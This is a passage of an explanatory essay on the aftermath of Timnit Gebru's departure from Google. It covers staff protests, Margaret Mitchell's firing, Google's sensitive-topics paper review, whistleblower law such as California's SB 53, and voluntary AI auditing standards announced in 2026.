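Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff in a memo on 9 December. He said he would investigate the circumstances of Gebru's exit and work to restore trust, according to Kahn, who cites a report by Axios. A week later, the Ethical AI team wrote to Pichai to demand an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

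The review ended in February 2021. Dean told staff he was sorry that Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity". He was apologising for how Gebru left, and Google still maintained that she had resigned when Simonite's article appeared in June. On 19 February, Google announced changes to its diversity policies and fired Mitchell. AIWI, an organisation that documents whistleblowing cases in AI, calls the review a three-month investigation, although only about ten weeks passed between Pichai's memo and 19 February.

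Google made diversity part of executives' performance reviews and put Marian Croak in charge of all its responsible AI teams, including Gebru's former one. Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review process, but this change gave more people a say over research, and Simonite does not report that authors gained any right to learn who had objected to their work or why.

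Google said it feared that Gebru would spread the feedback. That fear cannot have come from her email to Brain Women and Allies, because she sent the email five days after Bengio read her the objections. Managers may have been thinking of earlier disputes, such as the mailing-list argument in the summer of 2020. A worry about leaks might justify hiding the reviewers' names, as academic journals often do. But journals send authors the comments, and by withholding them Google made it harder for Gebru to fix the faults it had found.

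## How did the episode change views of ethics teams inside AI companies?

Gebru told Hao in MIT Technology Review that companies could keep employing ethics researchers if several things changed. The researchers needed labour and whistleblower protection, and companies needed outside oversight, since she no longer believed they would regulate themselves. She wanted more independent research, funded by more than technology companies and DARPA, the US military's research agency. She also wanted universities and conferences to reconsider how much corporate money they took. Without such changes, she said, an industry ethics team risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, covering up problems that powerful people had no incentive to fix.

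Gebru believed that, to do useful work, ethics researchers should be free to question the basic premises of AI and be involved while a product was still being planned. She also wanted the people most affected by a product to have a say from the beginning. The Ethical AI team's change to Gmail's Smart Reply fell short of this standard because it corrected an existing feature. "Stochastic Parrots" came closer because it questioned whether laboratories should keep building larger language models. Gebru did not see universities as a refuge either, saying that the industry's racist and sexist habits start in academia and that people move back and forth between the two.

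By June 2021 Gebru was more pessimistic. She told Simonite that she could not imagine working in the industry in the near future, and she conceded the point to a friend who had warned her that Google was impossible to change. She was judging Google and her own career, and did not rule out useful work by other people. Brown reports in *Ex-Google researcher* that she argued AI workers need whistleblower protection, which would matter little if she thought critics should not work for these companies. Some employers may not have wanted her anyway. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2022), she said she had known that many large technology companies would blacklist her.

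In 2020 Gebru had asked for independent research alongside the companies' own. In 2026 she went further on funding. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for Scientific American (Satyanarayana, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that the incentives in science should have nothing to do with corporations or the military and that funding should come from elsewhere. But Satyanarayana's question was about American science in general, so Gebru may still accept company ethics teams on her earlier conditions.

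### Protests and departures

On 3 December 2020, Google Walkout for Real Change published an open letter that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Kahn reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed it by the next morning. VentureBeat counted 1,600 employees and more than 2,600 others on 7 December, and MIT Technology Review counted over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others on 15 December. AIWI's *Timnit Gebru* gives a total of about 7,000, including some 2,700 employees, so nearly everyone who signed did so within two weeks. They had little to go on except what Gebru, her colleagues and Dean had said, so the numbers are better evidence of how angry people were than of who was right. Google's employees were taking a risk by signing, though, and Gebru told Hao that she worried for them.

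Some computer scientists also refused to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its position on Gebru. Conferences rely on volunteers to review papers, and Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation. Google employees also led some of these conferences. Hugo Larochelle, who led Google Brain's team in Montreal, was general chair of NeurIPS that year. He praised Gebru's work but did not answer VentureBeat's question about corporate influence on academic research.

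The Ethical AI team's letter to Pichai asked for an apology and Gebru's reinstatement. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, report that the team also wanted Google to offer her a more senior post and commit publicly to academic integrity. The team wrote that its research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests". According to a copy VentureBeat obtained, the team also asked to keep Bengio as its manager and warned that companies sometimes use reorganisations to sideline activists. In February 2021 Google reorganised and placed the team under Croak, and Bengio later left. One person familiar with the matter told VentureBeat that Google had discussed merging its AI fairness groups before Gebru's exit, so the reorganisation may have had other causes.

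Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. According to Simonite's sources inside the company, she had written a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory, because she was confident that sexism and racism had played a role in Gebru's exit. Google said she had triggered a security system and broken several rules, including by taking confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. When Google first cut off her access, the Alphabet Workers Union said it was "concerned" about retaliation, as Kahn (2021) reported. Employees had formed the union that January, partly because of what happened to Gebru. Mitchell may have broken the rules, and Google may also have enforced them more strictly because she had supported Gebru. Outsiders can't tell without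 knowing how Google treated other employees who copied their own email.

David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, publicly quit over its treatment of Gebru. Two members of the Ethical AI team, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, left in early 2022 to join Gebru's institute and published their resignation letters. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) describes a team they loved inside a company they had stopped trusting. Hanna recalled senior managers yelling at colleagues who pointed out harm that Google's products were doing. She also wrote that, as one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff, she knew Dean was wrong to claim that a wide range of researchers, social scientists and ethicists took part in reviewing papers. Dylan Baker wrote that most of the work Google rewarded dealt with ethical concerns superficially at best. Both were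 hardly neutral, since they were going to work with Gebru again, but they had stayed on the team for more than a year after she left. Their letters suggest that an ethics team can be a good place to work and still have little power over the company.

Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 research grant from Google. When he applied in December 2020, he had considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship shortly before publishing the Stochastic Parrots paper. Nine Democrats in Congress, including Yvette Clarke and Cory Booker, wrote to Pichai to ask about the firing, the integrity of Google's research and its efforts to reduce bias in large language models. Mitchell had anticipated this kind of trouble and, while trying to save the paper, told executives that publishing it would help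 Google argue that it could police itself.

Dean admitted to the technology site CNET in May 2021 that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The company did not change its product plans, and at its developer conference that month it announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

Gebru raised money for her own organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to suffer its harms. According to AIWI, DAIR received over $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. No technology company can order DAIR's researchers to withdraw a paper, but they depend on donors and lack an employee's access to company systems. In September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award,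 an international prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

### Can critics work from the inside?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told Simonite that people had once hoped for some self-regulation by technology companies, but that everyone now knew "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, expected a clearer split between research in companies and research elsewhere. She thought Google had told critical researchers that it would not tolerate them. Whittaker had left Google herself in 2019 after clashing with managers over AI ethics and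 a Pentagon contract, so she already had reason to hold this view before Gebru's case supported it.

Outsiders are freer to publish than company ethicists, but the main difficulty with relying on them is access. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that company ethicists are a key check on AI systems and sometimes the only one, because companies typically build the systems with proprietary data and often only their employees can examine them. Still, Gender Shades exposed the failures of face software by testing commercial services, and the Stochastic Parrots paper relied on published studies, so a team with no one from Google could have written it. But Patterson and colleagues needed Google's internal information to correct the famous carbon estimate, and it took Google's own engineers to change Smart Reply.

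In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed a way to keep company research credible. Industry researchers would disclose who had vetted their work and how, which was much the same information Gebru had requested from Kacholia about her own paper. Corporate laboratories would also set up channels for whistleblowers. Savannah Thais, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the proposal, told Simonite that Gebru's firing had brought the issue into the mainstream. Disclosure would let readers discount a paper that lawyers had edited, but it would not help when a company blocked a paper, because readers would never see it. Whistleblowers could report such cases, although with an internal channel the company would judge complaints against itself.

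In a March 2021 letter, Google Walkout called for tougher measures, urging conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers. Refusing lawyer-edited papers would give companies a strong reason to keep lawyers away from research, but it would also punish authors who had objected to the edits.

In *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, Langford agreed that Google had behaved badly but opposed a boycott of its papers. He wrote that many Google researchers were supporting Gebru at some risk to their jobs, and that refusing to review their work would punish people who had no part in the decision. He also argued that because machine-learning conferences are nonprofits, cutting off sponsorship would force them to charge everyone more or give less to students and diversity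 programmes. He objected to treating all industrial research as bad, since practices differ so much between companies.

He worried more about secrecy. If academics shunned company researchers, he argued, companies might stop publishing their findings, as they do in some other fields. Progress would slow, and researchers would find it harder to change jobs. He preferred that Google be punished by having trouble hiring and keeping researchers. Top researchers can choose between employers, and many would hesitate to join one that might block their papers. He had seen good people keep leaving a company for several years after it closed its Silicon Valley laboratory.

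Langford's objections to a general boycott are convincing, but they apply less well to FAccT's suspension of Google's sponsorship. A conference on accountability risks its credibility by taking money from a company in the middle of such a dispute, and the suspension did not stop Google's researchers from submitting papers. The job market also gives little protection to ethics researchers in particular. Simonite notes that jobs outside the big companies are scarcer and pay much less, especially for people without a computer science doctorate. A social scientist on an ethics team therefore can't leave Google as easily as a star engineer can.

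Google told critics that hundreds of its employees still worked on responsible AI and that it would hire more. It portrayed Gebru and Mitchell's group as a small part of that effort. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Croak would oversee about 100 AI researchers, many more than the dozen or so on the Ethical AI team. Staffing on this scale countered the fear that Google was giving up on the subject, but it did not resolve Gebru's complaint about whether such employees could publish findings the company disliked. One of VentureBeat's sources also wondered whether Google would pay for people to do the work inside products, since the existing teams were tiny compared with the products they had to cover.

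### Was this an isolated case?

Google also tried to change papers other than Gebru's. The Verge's *Google reportedly asked employees to ‘strike a positive tone’ in research paper* summarises a Reuters investigation from December 2020 into a "sensitive topics" review. Three employees told Reuters that Google had added this review in June 2020, on top of its standard check, which is meant to stop researchers from giving away trade secrets. The new review requires researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they evaluate Google's own services for bias. Other sensitive subjects include race, gender, political ideology, China, Israel and the oil industry.

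Reuters found that a manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on services such as YouTube. The researchers then removed every reference to Google's products. Reuters also found that researchers softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate in a paper on understanding foreign languages after reviewers asked them to.

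The lawyers' edits that Carlini complained about softened the paper's findings and removed mentions of Google's own technology. He compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". VentureBeat, citing Reuters, quotes a co-author of such a paper calling the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". Carlini worked on machine learning and had no part in Gebru's arguments with managers about diversity, so his complaint makes it harder to blame the whole problem on her personality or politics.

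In each of these cases Google allowed the research to appear after changes, but it gave Gebru no list of changes that would have let her paper appear with the Google names on it. That part of her treatment looks exceptional, though the aim may have been similar. Deleting mentions of Google's products from a critical paper and deleting Google's employees from the author list both distance the company from the criticism. It is unclear whether the sensitive-topics review played any part in stopping the Stochastic Parrots paper.

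All of this evidence comes from one company, and Langford's remark about Microsoft Research suggests that not every company controlled papers so closely. But the head of an ethical AI team at another technology company agreed with Stark that companies had embraced the field before its researchers began asking harder questions. This person told Simonite that Google and most others "did not count on the field becoming what it did".

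For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention from colleagues focused on launching products. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, but ethical improvements are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they depended on. As a result, people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. An interview study cannot show how common these problems are, but the findings resemble what Gebru and Mitchell described. They suggest that an ethics team can fail even if no one censors its papers, because no one has to act on its advice.

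### Legal protection and outside audits

About two days before her exit, Gebru asked publicly about legal protection for whistleblowers in AI ethics. IFOW's *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination in AI* (2021), from a British institute that studies work, notes that American law offered little protection in such cases. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report that an employer is breaking the law or endangering the public, and the Stochastic Parrots paper accused Google of neither. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley who had studied how these laws apply to AI, told VentureBeat that the laws were "totally insufficient". She feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then stop them from speaking.

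In a March 2021 letter, Google Walkout asked lawmakers for stronger worker protections. The idea also had support beyond the protesters. A week earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended that the government protect workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which bars developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, but it would probably not have helped Gebru. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report breaches of the law itself or dangers from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.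 Gebru's team studied social effects such as discrimination, and its paper was about energy use, bias and misleading text. SB 53 also protects reports to managers or the authorities, but doesn't give employees a right to publish research.

Gebru's email to Brain Women and Allies might have had a stronger claim to legal protection than the paper. US and California law already forbids employers to punish workers for opposing discrimination, and in the email she complained about how Google treated women and marginalised people. A court would have had to decide whether her complaint qualified, and whether Google ended her job because of it or because she, as a manager, had told colleagues to stop their diversity work.

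Outside oversight, the other main condition Gebru set in 2020, has progressed further. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. In an interview two days later, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

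On 3 December 2026 the White House set dates for putting the standards into practice. It said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outside audits are closer to what Gebru asked for than anything Google offered her team in 2021. But the agreement is voluntary, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves. An auditor checking a company's safety controls might also never learn that managers had blocked a research paper. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and would help a researcher in Gebru's position only if they covered the review of research or retaliation against employees.
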